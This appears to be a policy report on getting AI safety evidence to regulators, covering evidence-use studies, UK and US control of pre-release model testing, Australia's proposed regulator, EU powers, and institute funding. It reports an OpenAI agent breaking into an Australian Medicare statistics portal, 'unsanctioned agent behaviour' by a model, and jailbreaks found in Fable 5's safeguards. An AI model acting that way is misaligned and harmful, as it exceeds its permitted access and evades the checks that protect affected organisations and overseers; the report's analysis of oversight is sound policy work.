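The closest test of relationships against documents took place in the US Congress. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a programme that matched them with researchers or to a control group that received publicly available research resources. Programme staff first asked each office what it was working on in child and family policy, then trained researchers with the right expertise and arranged for them to meet with the office.

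Over the next six months, the share of offices that introduced a bill containing research language was 23.3% higher in the matched group than in the control group. Matched offices also valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, but they valued using it directly to make policy no more than control offices did.

A bill counted, for example, if it cited a study or merely called for one. An office could therefore score well by adding a citation to a bill it had already planned. Crowley and colleagues didn't measure whether the bills became law or worked better. Two of them had also taken on the programme they were testing. Guillot-Wright and Oliver, who studied how the programme developed, say in *Improving the Influence of Evidence* that more evidence is needed on what produces such relationships and what they lead to.

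An earlier pilot suggests that the arguments for written advice and for lasting relationships conflict less than they seem to. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the pilot matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence, including briefs, speakers and policy analysis. The relationships thus created demand for written advice on subjects the offices had chosen.

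Bonargent (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger but weaker comparison of more than 500 research projects in development economics. Policy changes were 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to follow projects that researchers had developed with policymakers. But officials may prefer to join studies of policies they already want, in which case they might have made the same changes without the partnership.

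### Officials who notice the result but not its precision

Even when officials read the research, they may draw the wrong lesson. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed officials, aid staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated the effects of development programmes, saw new results, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and their confidence intervals.

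Someone who follows the rules of probability would revise an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the old estimate's variance (the square of its typical error) divided by the sum of that variance and the new result's variance. *k* is therefore larger when the new result is more precise.

Suppose a regulator believes that a monitoring system stops 40% of AI-assisted intrusions, with a typical error of 10 points. A careful test then gives a figure of 60%, with the same typical error. *k* is 100/200, or 0.5, so the regulator should move to 50%. If a small test gives 60% with a typical error of 30 points, *k* is only 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the regulator should move to 42%. A regulator who uses a *k* of 0.3 for both tests would move to 46% each time, adjusting too little after the careful test and too much after the small one.

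Vivalt and Coville found this kind of bias, along with a tendency to give good news more weight than bad. Together, the two biases could lead people to overestimate a programme's effect by almost 10% and to put a range around their estimate that was 31% too narrow. Researchers' biases weren't significantly smaller than officials'.

Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A bank's directors would probably have learned more about UK AISI's April test from "three successes in ten attempts" than from "30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%", though a brief can include both.

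Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops completed the survey, mostly because they had to fit it into breaks. The attendees had come to learn about evaluating programmes, so other officials may do worse. The experiment also measured beliefs over only a few minutes and didn't follow any real decision.

### What the four studies predict

None of the researchers tested secondments, in which a specialist works temporarily inside the regulator, so the secondment column in particular is inference.

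| Study | A brief | A training course | A secondment | A standing partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Can change a cheap, simple practice if a leader takes it in | One session may be enough for a simple practice | Adds little when the practice is simple | A trusted host helps to bring leaders in |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Can change an existing routine but seldom starts a new one | Helps little unless leaders make the work a priority | Helps most if the specialist sets up a routine before leaving | Doesn't guarantee adoption, even with good evidence |
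| Crowley and colleagues | Does less than contact with researchers | Training researchers as well as officials may help | Should bring more research into drafts | Brings more research into drafts, with unknown effects on final decisions |
| Vivalt and Coville | Readers overrate good news and vague results, but sample sizes help | Could help if it teaches people to weigh precision | Won't remove the biases, because researchers share them | May reinforce biases that both sides share |

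The studies support routines more strongly than briefs or relationships alone. For example, a water regulator that already asks companies who can access their pumps remotely could add a question about AI agents to the same form, and a brief might well be enough to prompt that. A new programme of AI inspections would need staff, a budget and the director's support. With that support, a seconded specialist could help arrange the staff and budget.

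A specialist can also be too persuasive. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. The policymakers would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and most such programmes raise enrolment by less than that. This is reasonable if the expert knows something the evaluation missed, but otherwise a regulator who follows her advice can end up with a much less effective policy.

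### What carries over to AI

Many findings about AI will go out of date sooner than a finding about tax letters, which is likely to hold for years. Hjort and colleagues checked for changes 15 to 24 months after their session. If UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held for that long, models could complete hacking exercises nine to 34 times as long by the time the researchers checked. A brief can still give advice that ages slowly, but a regulator that relies on a specific limit to what models can do needs someone to tell it when models have passed that limit. This favours a continuing relationship, or at least a brief that someone keeps up to date.

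Feedback on AI safety advice is also worse. A city that rewrites a letter asking for payment can count the payments, whereas many AI safety measures are meant to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. For example, a regulator might oversee 50 water companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted incident, and be considering a rule that would halve that chance. If incidents are independent, the chance of an incident-free year is 36% without the rule and 61% with it, so the regulator would learn very little from one such year. Officials with so little feedback have to rely more on their trust in the adviser, which strengthens the case for lasting relationships, but they also find it harder to detect a poor adviser.

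Uncertainty is a problem for both written advice and lasting relationships. People tend to read too much into results from a small number of attempts on a cyber range. A specialist who answers questions can warn against this several times, while a brief offers only one chance to do so, but the specialist may share the bias.

How closely research matches the user's own setting also matters. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* cites American and British field experiments in which officials engaged more with summaries that used data from their own area. Most AI evaluations concern a simulated network or a general test, neither of which is specific to any user's area. Better presentation could help if the writer can get local facts, such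 as how many of the companies a regulator oversees use the type of controller in the test. But companies may share those facts only with someone they know.

### What is known about AI advice itself

There is little direct evidence on whether written advice or lasting relationships change decisions. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) describes a workshop that Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons held in Britain on AI systems that build long relationships with their users. Four of the 13 participants worked in regulatory bodies, and the others came from universities, think tanks, civil society and the private sector.

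Participants thought AI safety researchers had won governments' attention by presenting numerical results, making concrete proposals, such as testing a system by attacking it, and suggesting additions to existing rules instead of sweeping new ones. The last point is consistent with what happened in the American cities. Participants also favoured long-term relationships with policymakers. Because findings about AI change quickly, they suggested evidence reviews that researchers keep up to date. Such a review would be as convenient as any other document, and the updates would provide some of the continuity of a relationship.

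These views are sensible, but they come from a small, selected group. Pi and colleagues say that their interpretation shaped the themes they reported, and they didn't track what the four regulatory staff read at work or which decisions that reading changed. A useful next study would ask 30 regulators for their last AI-related decision and trace every document and conversation that influenced it.

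Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite civil servants in Pakistan to AI training. In a survey of related research, DellaVigna and colleagues list a 2022 paper by the same three researchers on AI training for 301 Pakistani deputy ministers, and they describe the outcome it measured as support for using AI in policy. A course could easily increase that support without helping officials judge a safety test, for example by noticing that a supplier had tested its product only ten times.

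### A trial that could settle more of it

An experiment could randomly assign regulators to three groups for a year. All of them would receive the same six briefs on AI findings. The first group would receive only the briefs. Each regulator in the second group would also get a seconded AI specialist, and each in the third would also get money for an additional ordinary staff member. Without the third group, nobody could tell whether a specialist had helped because she understood AI or because the office was short-staffed.

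The trial should measure whether regulators act on the findings that justify action and not on the others. Before it starts, a panel of engineers and former regulators could choose three findings that should change what a regulator in each sector does, and three true findings that should not. Assessors who don't know the group assignments would then check dated records for a changed rule, inspection question or piece of guidance. Counting how often regulators cite the briefs or act on them would be less useful, because a specialist could add citations without changing anything and some findings don't justify action.

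If regulators with briefs alone acted on 50% of the findings that mattered and 40% of those that didn't, the gap would be 10 percentage points. If regulators with specialists acted on 45% and 10%, the gap would be 35 points. The second group would have acted less often but been much better at judging which findings mattered. In month nine, every regulator would also receive a correction to an earlier brief, and the assessors would record which regulators revised a decision because of it. This would test whether relationships help with findings that go out of date.

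The main difficulty is recruiting enough regulators. The trial would need about 40 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in a yes-or-no outcome. It would need about 360 in each to detect a rise as small as the one among the Brazilian mayors, from 32% to 42%. Britain has too few sector regulators for either. Most American states have separate regulators for banking, insurance and utilities, so a trial with 120 of them is possible, though the organisers would have to persuade nearly all of them to join. The placements would cost $10m, at $150,000 for each specialist and $100,000 for each ordinary post.

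Researchers have run trials like this with busy officials before. Besides the trial with 96 congressional offices, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial on how state legislators use research in public. Regulators would be more willing to join if those given only briefs could have a specialist the following year, but the comparison would then end after 12 months, too early to see whether the benefit outlasted the secondment.

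The organisers should also record beforehand whether each regulator already has a form, rule or inspection that each finding could fit into. If briefs alone work as well as specialists where one exists, funders could send those regulators briefs and reserve the specialists for regulators without one.

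## Whether advisers can be independent when others control access

A specialist seconded to a water regulator can explain a model's test results only if someone was able to run the tests. To judge a new frontier model, outside testers need the model itself. They also need the developer's documents on what its own staff found and its incident reports, because outsiders can't recreate everything a company's agents do in training or on other people's networks. A few companies hold all of this, and most of the leading ones are American, so the US government can restrict who else gets it.

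Whoever controls access can distort the advice without editing it, by choosing which models testers see. Suppose companies finish ten new models in a year, only the two strongest can complete an attack on an industrial plant, and testers get eight of the ten. If the two withheld models are picked at random, testers will miss both dangerous ones only about 2% of the time. If somebody withholds the two strongest, testers will always miss both and can truthfully report that no model they tested could attack a plant.

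### Voluntary access or legal powers

UK AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, which have advantages. A government can sign one quickly and amend it when a new kind of model appears, whereas a law has to define which companies and models it covers. A company that doesn't expect a fine may be more candid about an unfinished product, and testers can start early. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weeks before its Fable 5 model launched, when UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

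Critics reply that early access to a model is of limited use to a tester who can't stop its release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that in the same tests UK AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards before the launch, including some that might extract instructions for making dangerous substances. He said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and he wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

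The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the model but did not confirm what the peer said it had found. Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safeguards very broadly, and that narrower jailbreaks are probably unavoidable. The peer's account and Anthropic's could both be true.

The minister said the institute got early access because developers respect it, and that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own sectors. Even if that is true, a water regulator can only tell water companies to prepare for a model and has no say in whether Anthropic releases it. By August the government was defending the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

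The companies support some government oversight. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the US administration for a fixed review procedure because they disliked its case-by-case decisions.

A British law could make a company choose between submitting its model and giving up British customers. It couldn't make an American company defy an American export order, and it would have little power over a model the company didn't offer in Britain. Both situations arose in 2026.

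### The American order of June

Anthropic's strongest model at the time had two versions, Fable 5 for general release and Mythos 5 for selected users. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

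Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the flaws this revealed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of the evidence against its product.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, GovCon Wire reported. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of access to 1 July. By then Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government, including one on access to models and evaluation before release.

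Anthropic announced both the order and its lifting. In August, Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision, and that Europe had no say in it and no means of appeal. A hospital that had started using Fable 5 to check its software would have had to find another tool overnight.

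### The missing model of September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that month that the institute didn't have it. The Indian Express reports that his letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. That restriction doesn't fully explain why UK AISI didn't get access. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI had been able to test it.

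One possible explanation is that the institute had annoyed the company. It had published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 during the summer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But the institute had also documented unauthorised actions by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. This counts against the idea that companies punish criticism by withholding the next model, though two companies are a very small sample.

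A different explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

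Unnamed officials in both governments support the claim that the request was made, which makes it fairly credible, but no named official has acknowledged it. It is less certain that the request is why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave a different reason and nobody has published the date of the request.

The wording also changed as the story spread. The one-line summary in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, states that the institute "won't be granted access", which omits the condition about a US review. But a delay can do much of the same damage as a refusal. If a company finishes a model 35 days before launch and the US review takes 30 of them, British testers get five days instead of five weeks. That may be enough to confirm that a safeguard fails, but it leaves the developer little time to fix it.

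De Zoete argued that the institute could still test a range of models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a good answer on capabilities. If Astra can break into a certain kind of network, a bank should prepare for that whether or not anyone in Britain has tried Mythos 5.1. The answer is weaker on safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testing OpenAI's doesn't show whether Anthropic's are effective.

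### What the October announcement settled

In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was working with the US government and testing the latest generation of models, of which he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation after talks with Washington, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome would be.

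The announcement confirms that the institute had access to at least one of the newest American models. It doesn't establish that the institute received Mythos 5.1, or what Britain agreed to in the talks. Ministers have never confirmed any wider loss of access.

Outsiders have few ways to find out more. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in January, Narayan (2026) said that the government gives no running commentary on which models are being tested. MPs have had trouble too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, got no reply until that week, and was then offered a date when members were away.

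The institute could reduce the problem without revealing confidential information. Twice a year, it could publish how many frontier models it had asked for, how many it had received before release, and how many days it had to test each one. A regulator reading "no tested model could do this" could then judge how much the testers might have missed.

### The Medicare portal

Better access to models would not have helped with Australia's main incident of the year. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed files. The government found out in September and told the public on the 23rd. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the files held no sensitive personal data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said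 the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A tester with access to the model could have learned that such an agent was able to enter a portal like this, but not that one had done so. Only OpenAI, or someone reading the website's records closely, could have reported that. The government still waited at least 75 days, even though Australia's AI Safety Institute has memorandums with frontier AI companies.

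Other organisations can lose evidence they need during a delay like this. Suppose a hospital runs a similar portal and deletes its access records after 60 days. On 17 August it would have deleted its records for 18 June, so a warning in September would come too late for it to check whether an agent had visited that day.

The criminal law did not fill the gap either. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation.

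The government ordered a rapid review across its agencies, led by the prime minister's department, and published the 18 recommendations on 10 November. The reviewers recommended that it consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, when an AI system behaves in ways its developer didn't intend or an agent causes a cyber incident. They also suggested exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. They proposed considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm.

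Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations and said work had begun. They have not released the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister said the report showed Australia already had "really good" cyber protections, but a hospital's security manager has no way to check that claim without the full text.

### The regulator Australia has proposed

On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate for a new AI regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, quickly report incidents to the government, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond as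 standards change. Companies that failed to comply would face "significant penalties".

None of this is law, and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. It hasn't published a draft bill, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company, and it hasn't settled what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means.

Australia's AI Safety Institute would support the regulator, but accounts of its role differ. Information Age reports that the institute would carry out the independent assessments, while Piper Alderman says it would provide technical expertise and treats the form of the evaluations as an open question. If the institute does carry out the assessments, developers may be less candid with it because its findings could lead to a fine.

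Incident reports raise the same difficulty, because penalties could discourage companies from filing them. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has broken into a website. If it reports the break-in, it will be fined A$10m. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out and fined A$50m, which is an average cost of A$5m. A company that cared only about money would therefore stay silent. Lawmakers could change that by raising the penalty for concealment above A$100m or reducing the cost of reporting below A$5m.

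"Limited use protections" would restrict how far an enforcer can use information against the company that volunteered it. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them to frontier AI companies in October, and the rapid review recommended exploring something similar. The November announcement doesn't mention these protections. Without them, the proposed criminal offence could make companies more careful with their agents but also slower to admit what the agents have done.

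Even a prompt report to the new regulator would leave a step undone, because somebody in government would still have to warn the hospitals.

### Who can refuse, and who gets to know

Australia's proposal is one of several ways to arrange outside testing, and a sector regulator would get something different from each.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse access | Who sees the results | What can be published or passed to a sector regulator |
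|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's voluntary agreements | The developer; the US government can also restrict it | The developer, the institute and the officials it briefs | The institute publishes some findings and can brief regulators, who have no right to the rest |
| Australia's proposed law | A company could refuse only by risking a penalty or leaving the market | Probably the regulator and the institute | Undecided, though companies would publish their safety frameworks |
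| The EU's AI Act | A company that refuses risks a large fine | The European Commission and any experts it appoints | Trade secrets stay confidential; some national authorities can request information about a model |
| The US executive order | The developer, since the scheme is voluntary | Federal security agencies | The tests are classified; trusted partners get early access to models |
| Companies' pledges to host evaluators | The company | The evaluators and the company | Whatever their agreement allows |

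The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's software interface or for the source code. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

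These powers leave a gap for critical sectors. They apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so they probably would not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it. European criminals might still steal the model or obtain a similar one later. A US export order could also make it impossible for a company to obey both governments, and withdrawing from Europe might then be its easiest option.

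The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these largely by the harm done, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in with effects as small as those in Australia might not count.

If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the European Commission's AI Office to obtain that information. For many systems in banks, that authority is the financial supervisor. Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody can judge how well this process works.

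### America's trusted partners

The American scheme gives some infrastructure companies the model instead of advice about it. Under the executive order of 2 June, if a model reaches the threshold in the agencies' secret hacking test, they ask its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to trusted partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the June directive as signs that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security.

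Developers can decline to volunteer, but the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models ten days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Companies will consider both actions when making that choice.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects to the NSA director's double role and the lack of criteria for partners. It adds that developers might decline because they can't examine the secret tests or check that officials apply them equally to every company. FAS also points out that wrongly flagging a model would delay its developer without improving security, while missing a dangerous one would let it be released without the safeguards it needed.

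On the choice of partners, FAS cites a similar scheme from 2021, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which never published clear criteria for joining. Its first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and AT&T. CISA's advisers later told the agency to be clearer about membership. FAS wants applicants to show what they would use a model for in a critical sector, that they can protect it, and that the public benefit matches the commercial advantage. They would also have to log their use. A commercial relationship with the developer would neither qualify nor disqualify them.

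These criteria would help a mid-sized electricity company that has good security but no political connections in Washington. They would do less for a rural water company, which would probably fail the security requirement. That company would need someone to turn the partners' experience into advice, but FAS doesn't propose requiring the partners to share it. Other parts of the system are also secret. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups from the left and the right had asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, but it had declined.

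### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. A few days earlier, Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents.

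An evaluator based inside an AI company could see things that UK AISI usually can't, such as a worrying test result on a model the company never releases, or an agent's misbehaviour on the day it happens. If an evaluator had been at OpenAI in June with the right to see incident records, and had been free to tell the Australian government about them, Australia might have heard about the portal that month.

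A pledge doesn't give evaluators that freedom. The company chooses whom to admit, can end the arrangement, and knows far better than the evaluators where to look. Evaluators who spend a year among the same colleagues may also start to see problems as the company does. The home government can still restrict access too. Its June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and would presumably have shut out a British evaluator working with them.

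The contract could deal with part of this by letting evaluators publish their findings after 30 days, except for passages that would help an attacker. Someone other than the company would judge those exceptions. The contract could also require the company to give a public reason if it removed an evaluator. For a hospital or a water utility, the most valuable clause would let evaluators warn an affected organisation or its regulator immediately, without asking the company first.

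## Whether the capacity lasts and reaches those who lack it

Suppose an evaluator inside an AI company calls a water regulator to warn that an AI agent has broken into a water company's network. Someone at the regulator has to understand the warning, work out which other companies are at risk and decide what to tell them. If the only person who could do that has left for a job at a bank, the evaluator's freedom to call is of little use.

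People who agree that this is a problem have different views on where to put the specialists. Some would gather them in one strong institute, national or shared between countries, that everyone else could ask for help. Others would spread them among the regulators, operators and countries that now depend on other people's judgement.

### Resignations and ministers

The first argument for a single institute is that a small team can easily lose all its specialists. Suppose a country has 20 people who can run and criticise an evaluation, and each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. A single institute would lose about five of them a year, and the other 15 could train replacements. If the 20 were instead split between ten regulators, each regulator would have a 6% chance of losing both its specialists within the year, and the chance of this happening to at least one regulator would be 48%.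 A regulator that lost both would have nobody able to judge the candidates to replace them.

In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent Australian MP Kate Chaney argues that UK AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview because it is well funded. She doubts that Australia's institute could have contributed much even if Anthropic had invited it. She is probably right that developers prefer testers who find things. But funding isn't enough to secure access, since UK AISI was still well funded in September, when it didn't get Mythos 5.1.

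People who favor spreading specialists across regulators reply that a central team has to choose which requests to handle first. A hospital regulator's question about a note-taking tool will wait while the team tests a new frontier model for the prime minister. A specialist who works at the hospital regulator can also learn over several years which faults a pharmacist would catch.

They can add that a minister can quickly change the purpose of a single institute. If the chance of that is 10% in any year, it is 41% over five years. Ten regulators are harder to redirect at once, because each has its own legal duties and some, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, are funded by fees from the firms they supervise.

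Keeping specialists in one institute makes resignations easier to absorb, but spreading them across many organisations gives better protection against a change of government. A country could guard against both risks by keeping a central team and placing one specialist in each regulator, who would spend a day a week with that team. A regulator would still sometimes lose its specialist, but the central team would know who could stand in.

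### What three governments pay

Comparisons of the institutes' funding often mix annual figures with multi-year totals. Britain's science and technology department planned £66m for UK AISI in 2025/26, then £60m a year for the next four years, or £240m over those four years (DSIT, 2025). It described the £60m as enough to maintain current operations. At 2% inflation, though, £60m in the last of those four years would buy only as much as about £57m in the first.

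In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120m for testing, research and technical standards, with no years specified. It would raise the institute's budget to £100m a year over the three financial years from April 2027. The Indian Express had put the government's total backing at £360m before the October announcement, so that figure may not include the new money, even though it equals £240m plus £120m.

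The table converts other currencies at about $1.33 and A$2 to the pound.

| Institute | Period | Amount | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, existing plan | April 2026 to March 2030 | £240m | £60m |
| UK AISI, October addition | Not stated | £120m | £40m if spread over three years |
| US centre, current funding | October 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $10m | £7.5m |
| US centre, budget request | October 2026 to September 2027 | $28m | £21m |
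| Australian institute | Four years | A$29.9m | £3.7m |

The American $10m is a ceiling with no guaranteed minimum. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording Congress agreed as "up to $10,000,000", although *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the congressional committees that set the budget, treats the sum as an allocation. NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, gave the centre's current funding as $11m in June and asked for $28m for the year beginning in October. By 12 November, six weeks into that year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its spending bill.

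The same American budget request is an unusually clear example of the choice between concentrating capacity and spreading it. It would have more than doubled funding for the central AI testers while ending all $175m for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network that advises small manufacturers. The House's version of the budget kept the full $175m. The network doesn't serve water companies or hospitals, but it resembles the agricultural extension service, and a government trying to get AI safety advice to small firms would probably want something like it.

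AAP, the Australian news agency, reported that the Australian institute would get A$3.5m of its A$29.9m in the financial year then under way. A senator asked why it received so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. Its average yearly budget is about a sixteenth of what UK AISI plans to have, although testing a model costs as much for a country of 28 million people as for one of 69 million. This gives a small country a strong reason to share the testing, but a much weaker reason to share the work of supporting regulators, because Australia's hospitals and water companies need someone who knows Australian rules.

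Skilled people may be scarcer than money. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI has roughly 100 employees and pays those below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and that many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Even if all 100 earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5m, less than a quarter of the institute's £60m budget. Placing two such specialists in each of ten regulators at that salary would cost £2.9m a year, about 5% of the budget, but if they came from the institute, it would lose a fifth of its staff.

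### What British regulators received

Britain studied its regulators' needs before it founded UK AISI. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. Its researchers talked to staff at a range of regulators and found that some regulators were much readier to deal with AI than others. They proposed a shared hub at a politically neutral institution, where regulators could pool knowledge and get help with common problems. The hub would have been a compromise, with regulators sharing scarce experts but still making their own decisions.

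In February 2024 the government announced £10m, shared among all regulators, to help them develop research and practical tools for dealing with AI in their sectors. The total equals two months of UK AISI's planned budget. In May the House of Commons science committee called it clearly insufficient.

Four regulators with responsibilities for digital services, including the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, opened a joint AI and Digital Hub in 2024 with £2m of government money. The one-year pilot gave companies informal advice on questions that fell under more than one regulator. Its main purpose was to teach companies about regulation, though it may also have taught the regulators something about AI.

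It is hard to trace what the £10m bought. A regulator that hired an engineer with its share could keep getting advice, at least until the money ran out, while one that commissioned a report would have only the report. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock is easier to trace because its £1.2m a year until 2029 pays for staff to work through real products with developers. Those staff should be better at judging the next product even if none of the programme's recommendations becomes a rule. But they are learning about medical devices, which helps a bank supervisor very little.

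The Treasury's October package would help critical sectors mainly by giving them services. A new £70m centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy. Officials will also explore a regulatory sandbox for AI agents that defend networks. A rural water company could benefit from the scans without employing anyone who understands the model behind them. It would still need someone to decide which weaknesses to fix, and the trial on government code showed how quickly findings can accumulate. techUK has also called for better-skilled regulators, which a scanning service doesn't provide.

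The package also includes £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and up to £200m of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits can be used to run experiments but not to pay biologists, and the laboratory would depend on two American companies whose models the US government has already restricted once.

### What survived in Washington

The US Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. The board was unusual in bringing AI companies and critical-sector operators together so closely. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials.

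The board's main product was the November 2024 framework on who should be responsible for what. Two months later, after the change of president, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which had lasted about nine months. An order that broad is not evidence that anyone had examined the board's work and found it poor.

The board's members went back to their main jobs with what they had learned, but nobody was left to call them together. The board had not run tests, so it left no testing method for others to reuse. An electricity company can still read and follow the board's framework, but it can't ask the board what a passage means, and the board can't revise the framework to cover agents that break into websites during their own training.

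CISA, a permanent agency in the same department, remained and published the guidance on operational technology less than a year after the board ended. This suggests that such work is safer in an agency with its own staff and legal duties than in a committee that a minister can dismiss by letter, though a single comparison can't prove it.

The centre inside NIST has lasted longer than the board, but its leadership has been unstable this year. According to the Associated Press, its director left within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. In October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre still tests models but no longer publishes its reports on them. A state bank supervisor who got to know the staff there in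 2024 would probably have to make new contacts.

The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company whose models the centre tests may want this because it finds the testing useful, or because it would rather deal with one federal body than with 50 states. Either way, support from the companies could help the centre survive while making outsiders less sure of its independence.

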